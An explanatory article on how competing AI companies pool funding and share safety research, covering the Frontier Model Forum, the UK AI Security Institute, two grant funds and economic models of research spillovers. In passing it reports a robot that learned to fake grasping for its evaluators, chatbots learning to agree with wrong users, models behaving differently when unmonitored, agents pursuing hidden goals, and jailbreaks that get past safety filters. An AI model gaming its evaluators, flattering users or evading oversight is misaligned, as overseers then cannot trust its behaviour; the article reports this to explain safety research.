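# Pooled funding and joint research on AI safety among competing AI companies

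## Rival AI companies, safety research and the ways of sharing it

Companies that compete to build the most capable AI systems share part of the work of keeping those systems safe. They pay into common grant funds, their researchers write papers together, and they release tools that rivals use. A few have let a competitor test their models. Most of these arrangements date from 2023 or later, and they cover a small part of what the companies do. Each company keeps private nearly everything else about how it builds its leading models.

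### The companies and what they compete over

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba train models in or close to the same class. Any such list quickly goes out of date as models improve, and legislators have preferred to set thresholds based on the computation used in training. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in EU law and ten times higher, 10^26, in California and New York, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

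The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body to which most of the large American labs belong, defines a frontier model in *Our mission* as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. A lab that trails the leader by ten months therefore still qualifies. The FMF deliberately made the definition broad to include more of the companies that could contribute to its work.

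These companies compete for paying customers, investment, chips, electricity, and the fairly few people who know how to train very large models. Many customers can switch supplier fairly easily, so a lead of a few months matters, and companies treat techniques that make a model more capable as trade secrets. Much safety research doesn't generate sales by itself, but some of it improves the product, because a model that reliably does what its user meant is both safer and easier to sell.

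### What safety research consists of

Safety research is work to make AI systems behave as intended, to detect when they do not, or to prevent their misuse. Alignment is the part that deals with making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like being agreed with, so a model can learn to agree with a user who is wrong. Alignment researchers look for training methods that reward the model for correcting the user instead.

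Interpretability explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A researcher might record the numbers a model computes as it processes thousands of true and false sentences, then look for a pattern that separates the two. If the pattern also separates new true and false sentences, it gives some evidence about whether the model is treating its own answer as false. Many models also produce step-by-step reasoning in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is far easier to read than the numbers, but it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

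An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. One example in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* is the Virology Capabilities Test, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It has 322 questions, with original micrographs and photographs, on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Written instructions tend to leave out this practical knowledge, so a high score is a reason for concern, though it does not prove that a novice using the model could do the work.

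If such a test shows that a model knows dangerous virology, its developer can protect against misuse by training a second model to read the requests and answers and block those that would help someone make a weapon. Attackers then look for jailbreaks, meaning wordings that get past the block, and the developer tries to find them first.

### Five things a company can share

Money is the simplest thing to share. A pooled fund takes payments from several organisations and makes awards through one selection process. Examples include the AI Safety Fund, set up by the FMF's founding companies and several philanthropies, and the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A company that pays in gives up the cash and much of its say over who receives it, but discloses nothing about its own models. It gets research that outsiders may trust more because the company does not employ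 the researchers.

Joint authorship costs less money but leaves each company less freedom. Researchers at rival labs have to agree on the paper's wording, and their employers can no longer withhold the finding or take sole credit for it. However, a result found in two companies' models is harder to dismiss as a quirk of one. Some joint papers are position papers, which argue for research priorities or practices instead of reporting new results. A company that signs one mostly gains influence, because funders and officials notice when competitors endorse the same programme.

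Tools include test questions, software for running evaluations and sometimes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A company that releases a tool gives away the staff time that went into it, and somebody then has to maintain it. In return, the company gets bug reports, improvements, and results from other labs that it can compare with its own. A tool can also be released to selected groups instead of the public. SecureBio, for example, makes its virology questions available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The firm Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and at the time of the FMF's annual report their release was awaiting a review for information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread.

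Sharing access to models is a larger step. In a cross-evaluation, companies run their own safety tests on each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The testers may need some of the usual safeguards switched off to see what the model does without them. The company being tested risks having a rival find and publish an embarrassing fault, or learn something useful about how the model behaves. In return, its model goes through tests that its own staff did not think of.

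Companies can also share confidential information, such as a jailbreak that works on their own product or signs that someone has tried to steal a model. A company that does this reveals its weaknesses to the rivals best placed to benefit from them, and has to trust them not to pass the information on. In return, companies get early warning of attacks, since an attack that works on one model often works on others. The FMF's members signed an agreement for exchanges of this kind in March 2025.

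A company that shares in one of these five ways may not share in the others. It can contribute generously to a fund without giving rivals any access to its models, so the size of its contributions is poor evidence of how open it is.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the annual report for 2024-2025 lists the same six companies on the board. xAI and the Chinese labs are not among them. The FMF's three mandates are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. Its main concern is severe risk to the public, especially from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks,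 so it does a great deal of work on evaluation and misuse protection and less on alignment or interpretability.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the conditions for joining. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a safety record, meaning that it publicly acknowledges the risks, publishes guidelines for handling them, and has review processes that can delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations, and commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities and helping fund its safety efforts for at least three years. None of these conditions requires members to share research results with each other.

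The FMF is small, with operating revenue from members' fees of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. In both years, administration took more than a third of its spending. Company representatives make up the board, and four of the six in the latest annual report held posts in policy or public affairs. Under US tax law, the FMF is a 501(c)(6), the category for trade associations, which may lobby. The FMF states that it does not lobby, though it answers government consultations. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, also gave evidence to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

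The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) mostly publishes guidance. By September 2026 its *Publications* list held 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on topics such as how to secure AI agents and how to decide when a model's biological knowledge calls for extra safeguards. Only one item was labeled "research update". The FMF is therefore better understood as a place where companies compare practices and a channel for grants than as a laboratory.

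### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is the British government body that tests advanced AI, funds safety research and publishes testing software, including Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It matters to joint research among companies because it has no model to sell. A lab can open an unreleased model to AISI with less commercial risk than to a competitor, and several labs can use AISI's software without depending on a rival's. But AISI belongs to a government with its own security interests and is not a neutral academic institute. The link is close. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) also announced that Leung would be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

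### Standards, promises and slowdowns

Joint research is often confused with three other kinds of cooperation, partly because the same companies take part in all of them. The virology test illustrates the differences. If two labs write the questions together and check that the scores are meaningful, they are doing joint research, the only one of the four that leaves every company free to do as it likes with the result. A rule that every developer must run the test before releasing a model would be a common standard. If each lab announced that it would run the test and publish the score, that would be a promise about conduct. If the labs agreed not to train stronger models until the safeguards had caught up, that would be an agreement to slow development.

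The clearest case of the second is a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also published plans. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the three agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the federal government's role. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the companies were already in talks before 12 September, when Amodei publicly urged AI developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed the work.

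Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the group would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody had specified its enforcement powers. The labs had at first wanted federal oversight, but that version stalled when a draft executive order won too little support inside the Trump administration.

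By early December 2026 no news of a launch had appeared, which is consistent with the companies' timetable. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that under the plan for this new task force, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. It is unclear whether this would be the body the companies plan to launch. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the positions of five large developers and described them as "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

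Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes from a blog post in which Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. His objection has more force against a standard than against a joint paper, because a company can ignore a paper, but if customers come to expect a certificate, it must meet rules it had no part in writing. Research and standards still overlap, since a standards body can only require tests that somebody has already devised. The companies that do the research therefore have a head start in shaping the rules, and the FMF's first mandate includes support for standards.

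Promises about conduct are more common. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. The Accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company could keep all of these commitments without telling a competitor anything it had learned. But promises can also create work for joint research. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, every member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it would manage the most severe risks. The FMF then set out to develop a shared understanding of what these frameworks should contain.

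Slowing down is the most contentious of the three. Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development on 12 September 2026, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him publicly, but no contract backed their statements. An agreement to slow down would limit what the companies make and when they sell it, while a joint experiment leaves them free to compete.

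## Why competitors would share research at all

Research that one company pays for often helps its rivals, whether or not it meant to share anything. In the late 1980s, economists began to model what happens when competitors plan their research together. In these models, even purely selfish companies can profit from joint planning. Whether buyers also gain depends largely on how much the companies would have learned from each other anyway.

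### Spillovers and the precompetitive boundary

A spillover occurs when one firm benefits from another's research without paying for it, for example by using the research without buying the right to do so (Katz and Ordover, 1990). Among AI companies, this can happen when a researcher changes employer, when a rival reads a published paper, or when engineers work out from a product's behaviour how its maker probably trained it. A company that sets its research budget in its own interest ignores these benefits, so it tends to do less research than would be best for everyone. Publishing more would spread the benefits but weaken the incentive to fund the research. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, traces this dilemma to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who described it in 1962.

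Precompetitive research is research whose results rivals are willing to share because none expects to win customers by keeping them to itself. Whether a result qualifies therefore depends on whether companies expect it to win them customers, not on how basic the science is. A test of whether a model knows how to grow a dangerous virus is precompetitive if nobody chooses a chatbot because its maker has the better test. A technique that halves the cost of running a model is not precompetitive, even if the mathematics behind it is abstract. Such a technique may have large spillovers, perhaps reaching every rival within months as staff change jobs, but its owner would still want those months of advantage.

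Chip makers have pooled research on the grounds that companies can work together on research while still competing in the market, most famously in the American consortium SEMATECH.

### A model of two firms

The standard treatment is by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product. If they produce a total quantity Q, the price is a − bQ, so the price falls as they sell more. Each unit costs A to make before any research. If firm 1 does an amount of research x₁ and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's cost per unit falls to

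A − x₁ − βx₂

and firm 2's cost follows the same rule with the two amounts swapped. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the size of the spillover. At β = 0.2, a unit of the rival's research cuts a firm's costs by a fifth as much as a unit of its own. An amount of research x costs a firm γx²/2, where γ is a number that sets how expensive research is. Because of the square, each extra unit of research costs more than the last.

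The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. To solve the model one works backwards. Once both firms know their costs and compete on sales, firm 1 produces

[(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The last term in the bracket determines whether firm 2's research helps or hurts firm 1 overall. Each unit of that research helps firm 1 by cutting its costs by β. It also cuts firm 2's own costs by a full unit, so firm 2 produces more and pushes the price down, which hurts firm 1. The help outweighs the harm only if 2β − 1 is positive, which means β is above 1/2.

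A firm that decides alone ignores what its research does to the other. Its profit-maximising amount is

(a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Now suppose that the firms choose both amounts together, to make their combined profit as large as possible, but still compete on sales. They then count the effect on each other, which adds 2β − 1 to the 2 − β that each firm already counted for itself. The sum is 1 + β, and research per firm becomes

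(a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Joint decisions therefore raise research if β is above 1/2 and lower it if β is below.

If a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 4, then 4.5bγ is 18. With a small spillover of 0.2, each firm does 18/15.84 = 1.14 units of research alone and 12/16.56 = 0.72 jointly. They agree to do less together because they had been doing research partly to take sales from each other. With a large spillover of 0.8, each does 12/15.84 = 0.76 units alone and 18/14.76 = 1.22 jointly, because neither now minds that about half the benefit goes to the other firm.

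When the firms plan research together, total production falls from 7.58 to 7.25 if the spillover is small, which hurts buyers, and rises to 8.13 if it is large, which helps them. Each firm's profit rises by just under 3% in both cases. Companies therefore have a reason to plan research together whatever the spillover, and their eagerness to do so is no evidence that anyone else will benefit.

Firms that cooperate on research might also start to coordinate production. In the model, if the two firms with the large spillover did so, they would do even more research, 1.41 units each, but produce only 6.27 units in total. Sovinsky found that after a change in antitrust policy, the probability of joining a research joint venture fell by 41% on average among computer and chip makers, which is consistent with some ventures having served collusion. Competition law therefore limits what rivals may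 agree to in the name of research.

### Sharing results as well as budgets

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms coordinate how much research they do but share no additional findings, so β stays the same. This is an odd way to model a joint laboratory. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) separated coordinating budgets from sharing findings, and Hinloopen sets out the resulting types. In a research cartel, firms set their budgets together but do not exchange findings. In a research joint venture, they share all findings but each sets its own budget. In a "research joint venture cartel", they do both. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) restates the earlier result that when all firms in an industry do both, prices are lower and profits higher than when they do only one or neither.

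The formulas above help illustrate why competitors would share research. In a correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) noted that the spillover β can rise inside a cooperating group, up to 1 if the members communicate perfectly. Suppose the firms start with a spillover of 0.2 and full sharing raises it to 1, with the other numbers as before.

| What the two firms do | Research per firm | Fall in each firm's unit cost | Total production |
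|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone, share nothing extra | 1.14 | 1.36 | 7.58 |
| Set budgets together only | 0.72 | 0.87 | 7.25 |
| Share results only | 0.63 | 1.25 | 7.50 |
| Share results and set budgets together | 1.43 | 2.86 | 8.57 |

Sharing results without agreeing on budgets nearly halves the amount of research, because each firm can wait for the other to do the work. Costs then fall slightly less than if the firms had shared nothing. If the firms share results and also agree on budgets, costs fall more than twice as much. The calculation favors sharing in one respect, because it assumes that the firms' findings don't overlap.

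Most joint safety work among AI companies fits the third row. Labs publish findings and write papers together, but no lab lets its competitors set its safety budget. A pooled fund whose grantees publish is closer to the fourth row, at least for the money in the fund. Real companies also combine joint and private research. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that do both. In that model, joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, and its share grows with the spillover. What the firms learn from joint research also makes their private research more productive.

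Nor is one industry-wide group always best. Kamien and Zang found circumstances in which splitting it into two competing groups gives buyers lower prices.

### Where safety research departs from the model

The cut-off of 1/2 applies to two firms selling identical goods. In Hinloopen's more general version, the comparison also depends on the number of firms and how much their products differ. There are more than two frontier labs, and their models are similar but not identical, so the formula isn't a reliable way to find a real threshold for them.

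A deeper problem is that research in the model only cuts the cost of making the product. Some safety research has a similar effect. A company that finds a cheaper way to stop its chatbot inventing facts saves money or gains customers. But work on keeping an AI model from helping someone build a weapon mostly protects people who aren't the company's customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a related distinction between accidents that hurt a product's users, where extra safety can pay for itself up to a point, and accidents that hurt outsiders. Protecting outsiders need not raise profits at all, so even the amount of research that maximizes the companies' joint profits can fall far short of what the public would want.

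D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model also leaves out the harm that one AI company's accident could do to its rivals, which gives them a reason to share safety research. In the model, firm 1 gains if firm 2's costs go up, because it can sell more at a higher price. But a disaster caused by one lab's AI could bring public anger and new laws down on every lab. Suppose, for illustration, that a technique would cut a rival's chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, and that such an accident would cost every lab $10 billion. Giving the technique to the rival is then worth $100 million to the giver, even if the rival pays nothing. This reason to share depends on whether people blame the whole industry. If they blame only the lab concerned, its customers may move to its competitors.

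Labs also compete to be first, which a model of steady sales leaves out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger that each lab imposes on everyone from the contest for the prize. Shared safety findings can reduce the danger, but they don't change the prize and might even let labs go faster at the same level of risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Even if that rate is very close to the firms' top speed, one possible outcome is that both race at top speed. Better safety research would still be worth having in that case, but it wouldn't end the race by itself.

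### The argument for pooling, premise by premise

People who want labs to cooperate often say that safety research is precompetitive, so rivals should pool it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, makes a fuller case, that sharing safety methods would avoid redundant work, spread good techniques quickly and raise the minimum standard across the industry. Spelled out, the argument needs something like these premises:

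1. No lab expects to win customers by being the only one to have a given safety result.
2. A safety result from one lab is useful at the others.
3. Each lab gains when its rivals become safer.
4. Labs working separately do too little safety research, or do the same work twice.
5. Pooling doesn't cost more than it brings in, once one counts leaked secrets, legal risk and the danger of spreading harmful information.

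The easiest of these claims to accept is that one lab's results are useful to another, because the leading labs train broadly similar systems. Felstead adds that joint testing can catch blind spots peculiar to one company. Results from detailed work, such as a map of one model's internal workings, are less certain to be useful to other labs. The claim that each lab gains from safer rivals is plausible for the worst accidents, for the reason given above, but weaker for everyday faults, which mostly embarrass the company responsible.

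When spillovers are large and each firm decides alone how much research to do, firms would be expected to do too little. But as the table shows, this is a stronger argument for agreeing on budgets than for sharing results. The drawbacks of pooling vary a lot with what the labs share, which can range from money alone to access to their models.

The remaining claim, about customers, is the weakest of the five, and the term "precompetitive" depends on it. It assumes that safety research is all of one kind, with a fixed commercial value. The best-known piece of joint safety research by two leading labs suggests otherwise.

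### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. This works well in a video game with a score, but nobody knows how to write a score for cleaning a table properly, and a system trained on a slightly wrong score can learn the wrong behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented a practical way round this problem. Three of its authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind.

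Their system starts by acting at random. From time to time a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices to score behaviour. If it gives the two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the person's choices as well as possible. The system meanwhile practises to earn high predicted scores, and the person judges new clips as its behaviour changes.

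OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. When the company's researchers spent two hours writing a scoring rule by hand, the resulting flip was clumsier. They also describe a robot that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only looked like it was grasping.

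Both companies presented the work as safety research. Writing for DeepMind in *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explained that they were working with OpenAI because the field "needs to be open and collaborative" so that good practices spread as widely as possible. OpenAI announced that the two companies planned to keep collaborating on long-term safety. The tests used simulated robots and Atari games, so no customers were at stake and the research closely fit the definition of precompetitive. But the joint paper's introduction also included a second motive, which was that reinforcement learning would become useful for far more tasks if people could teach systems goals that are hard to write down.

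Five years later the technique was improving a commercial product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its use on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI was selling access to. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the system's outputs, mostly for requests that OpenAI's customers had sent in. People preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred the newly trained model 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have used only the text supplied, the share of answers with invented information fell from 41% to 21%. It is hard to say whether that drop is a safety result or a product improvement, and the distinction doesn't matter to customers.

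By then the knowledge had spilled over in the ways economists describe. The method had been published, and researchers had changed companies. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper at DeepMind in 2017, now co-led the OpenAI team. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it at OpenAI, went on to run Anthropic.

People disagree about how much the technique contributed to ChatGPT's success. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, argued that training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT became popular mainly because ordinary people could suddenly use a chatbot that was better than they expected. A critic replied that human feedback had removed an obstacle to selling language models, and guessed that ChatGPT had affected AI research as much as about $10 billion of investment would have. They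 later found that they disagreed less about the money than they had thought, once it became clear that the critic was comparing the $10 billion with a total of $200–500 billion. Neither could measure what would have happened without the technique.

Even on Christiano's lower estimate, the case is evidence against the idea that safety research is precompetitive by nature, because alignment work had produced something that customers pay for. A safety result can become commercially valuable after rivals have shared it, and this is more likely the better it works. I don't think this makes the 2017 collaboration a mistake for either company, since both got the method and neither could use it to shut the other out. But a lab that remembers the episode may examine the next proposal to publish an alignment technique with a competitor more closely.

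### Competing on safety instead

If customers pay partly for safety, perhaps companies should compete on it and keep their methods to themselves. The two-firm model offers some support for this, since with small spillovers each firm did 1.14 units of research under rivalry and only 0.72 under joint planning. A company trying to beat its competitors on reliability may work harder than one that has agreed on a common programme.

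*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar effect in a model of the AI business itself. One company supplies a language model to several firms that compete for the same buyers, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. An agency that invests in preventing such errors can take business from the others, so competition pushes them all to invest more than would maximise their combined profit. The supplier's safety work benefits every agency, but it cannot collect the full value of that benefit in fees, so it may invest too little. A frontier lab selling access to its models is in the supplier's position. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

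Competition rewards only the safety that buyers can see. Buyers soon find out if a chatbot invents facts, but they can't easily tell whether it would help someone build a bioweapon, or whether it behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being monitored.

Pressure from rivals can also make developers less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Their choices depended on their position in the race and on what had happened in earlier rounds. After accounting for those two factors, their measured appetite for risk did not significantly predict unsafe choices. Some kept choosing the unsafe option even when they faced a substantial risk themselves. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, and companies also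 have to consider lawyers, regulators and their reputations. Still, the findings make it harder to assume that a lab that is losing will become more careful.

Competition probably works well enough to get faults fixed when users notice them, so the case for pooling is strongest for dangers that users don't notice. Labs give up little by sharing research on those dangers, but they also earn little by doing the research, and each may be tempted to leave it to the others. An agreement in advance about who pays might remove that temptation, but publishing the results does not.

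## Funds that several companies pay into

A pooled fund, with one selection process for everyone's money, is the simplest way for rivals to settle in advance who pays for research. Since late 2023, frontier labs have paid into two notable funds of this kind, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project.

A company can also give grants on its own, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment grants in 2023. It picks the topics and winners itself, and it can tie the money to its products. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models, to support safety research on models with public weights. The credits help researchers who are short of computing power, and they bring Tinker new users.

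In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind announced a funding call of up to $10 million with the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British government's research agency ARIA. Google DeepMind is the only AI company taking part, so the programme required no agreement between competitors. Competing labs do not appear to have started a new joint fund in the second half of 2026. As The Information described it, the group that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September is a standards body rather than a grant fund.

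### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gives its size as more than $10 million. Part of the money came from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund, and this kept the companies at some distance from the grants.

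The first round began in April 2024, on terms the Frontier Model Forum set out in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian invited the grantees instead of holding an open competition, and asked them for new ways to test what frontier models can do and what risks they pose. The round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $330,000. They worked on biosafety tests, methods for assessing dangerous capabilities, and ways to detect deceptive behaviour by AI.

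The fund pays only for research on deployed models, so the companies don't have to show outsiders anything unreleased, and grantees can start work without asking a lab for special access. But grantees cannot find faults in time for the developer to fix them before customers use the model.

In late 2024 the fund issued open calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and synthetic content (text, images or sound generated by AI). It received more than 100 proposals. In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took over the fund and in November 2025 awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, whose names it published on 11 December.

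About a year passed between the calls and the awards. The timing makes Meridian's closure a plausible cause of the delay, though the FMF has not blamed it. Anyone who had proposed to test the leading models of late 2024 would have received the grant after newer models had replaced them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a mix of universities, non-profits and companies. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, is building monitors to catch an agent that pursues hidden goals while seeming to cooperate. These "black box" monitors use only what the agent does and writes, not its internal workings. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. A team at the University of Toronto is studying whether AI agents in a group can use sanctions to keep each other in line. Synthetic content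 was one of the four subjects of the calls, but none of the 11 project titles mentions it.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has published figures for the size of the fund that are hard to reconcile. Its *AI Safety Fund* page lists "$10 million+". Its *Annual Report* describes a $12 million initiative, and Meserole writes in the report's opening letter that more than $10 million has already been allocated. Yet the two rounds add up to only about $9.2 million. Running costs or smaller grants outside the two rounds could account for the difference, but the report has no breakdown. If $12 million is right, at most $2.8 million remains. The FMF plans to spend what is left on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", so the fund seems more likely to be winding down than preparing for another large open call.

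The grants are also large beside the FMF itself, at nearly twice its operating revenue for the 2024 and 2025 financial years combined.

### What the grants paid for

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) features two products of the fund in its annual report, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test and the set of bacterial prompts from Nemesys Insights. Both test whether a model knows dangerous biology. The two grantees finished in the first half of 2025, according to the forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

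Nemesys organised its prompts around the sequence of steps an attacker would have to complete. Scores for each step can show where the model gives the most help, which a single overall score cannot, so the developer can strengthen safeguards there first. The set comes with tools for running it and advice on reducing the risks it reveals.

Tests for biological weapons risk suit a pooled fund. Every lab that worries about this risk needs one, experts are expensive to hire, and a lab gains few customers by having a better test. If each lab wrote its own test, nobody could compare the scores. The drawback is that a weakness in a shared test gives every lab that relies on it the same blind spot.

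Both organisations won further grants in the second round, taking two of the 11 awards. SecureBio has moved from questions to tasks, and is testing whether AI agents can carry out work that could enable large-scale harm. Nemesys is running a human uplift study, which measures how much better people perform with a model's help than without it. Funding the two groups again is sensible if their first projects were good, though it left less for newcomers.

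The FMF has also paid for a biology uplift study outside the fund, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. The plan was to give novices a multi-step laboratory procedure, with one group allowed to use a leading AI model and the other only the internet. Comparing their success rates would show whether the model had helped. Such a study tests the real danger more directly than a written exam does.

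### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, public bodies in Britain and Canada, and several philanthropic and venture funders. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026 and brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, almost half of the new money. AISI reported these sums in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, but did not say how much each of the other companies gave.

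Most of the AI Safety Fund's grantees test existing models for particular dangers, while the Alignment Project funds research on ways to make AI systems safe in the first place. It recruits from fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and encourages people who have never worked on AI safety to apply. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get computing time from Amazon and advice from AISI's researchers.

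More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI scored them for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then worked with a research sponsor, an expert whom the project assigned to help improve the plan and budget. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. That was about 7% of all applications and nearly 60% of those shortlisted. In the AI Safety Fund's second round, roughly 10% of applications won funding.

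One award went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little drive to act in the world as possible. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI's announcement does not mention any arrangement for handling such conflicts of interest, though advisers may have had no part in choosing grantees.

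Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions an optimiser will reach. Their method follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from solutions that do well in tests but behave badly elsewhere.

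Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is studying failures so rare that ordinary testing would probably miss them. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in ten million conversations. A developer who ran a million test conversations would probably see no failure, but a product with hundreds of millions of users would fail many times a day. Statisticians have tools for estimating such small probabilities, but few people have applied them to language models.

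Jiang's grant also shows that a funder in the pool can share the application process with others but spend its own money in its home country. The grant is one of four that Brooks (2026) describes in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, contributed $1 million, presumably Canadian, and all four of the projects it supports are in Canada. Each gets $165,000 for a year and may get a second year of funding.

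In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI explained its contribution by arguing that labs are best placed to do research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in much theoretical work. Outsiders may also pursue ideas that fit no company's plans, and those ideas would matter most if the methods labs now favour stop working on stronger systems. This is a reasonable case for funding outsiders. It also fits the commercial logic of precompetitive research, because a theorem that might help with alignment in ten years gives competitors very little they can sell next year.

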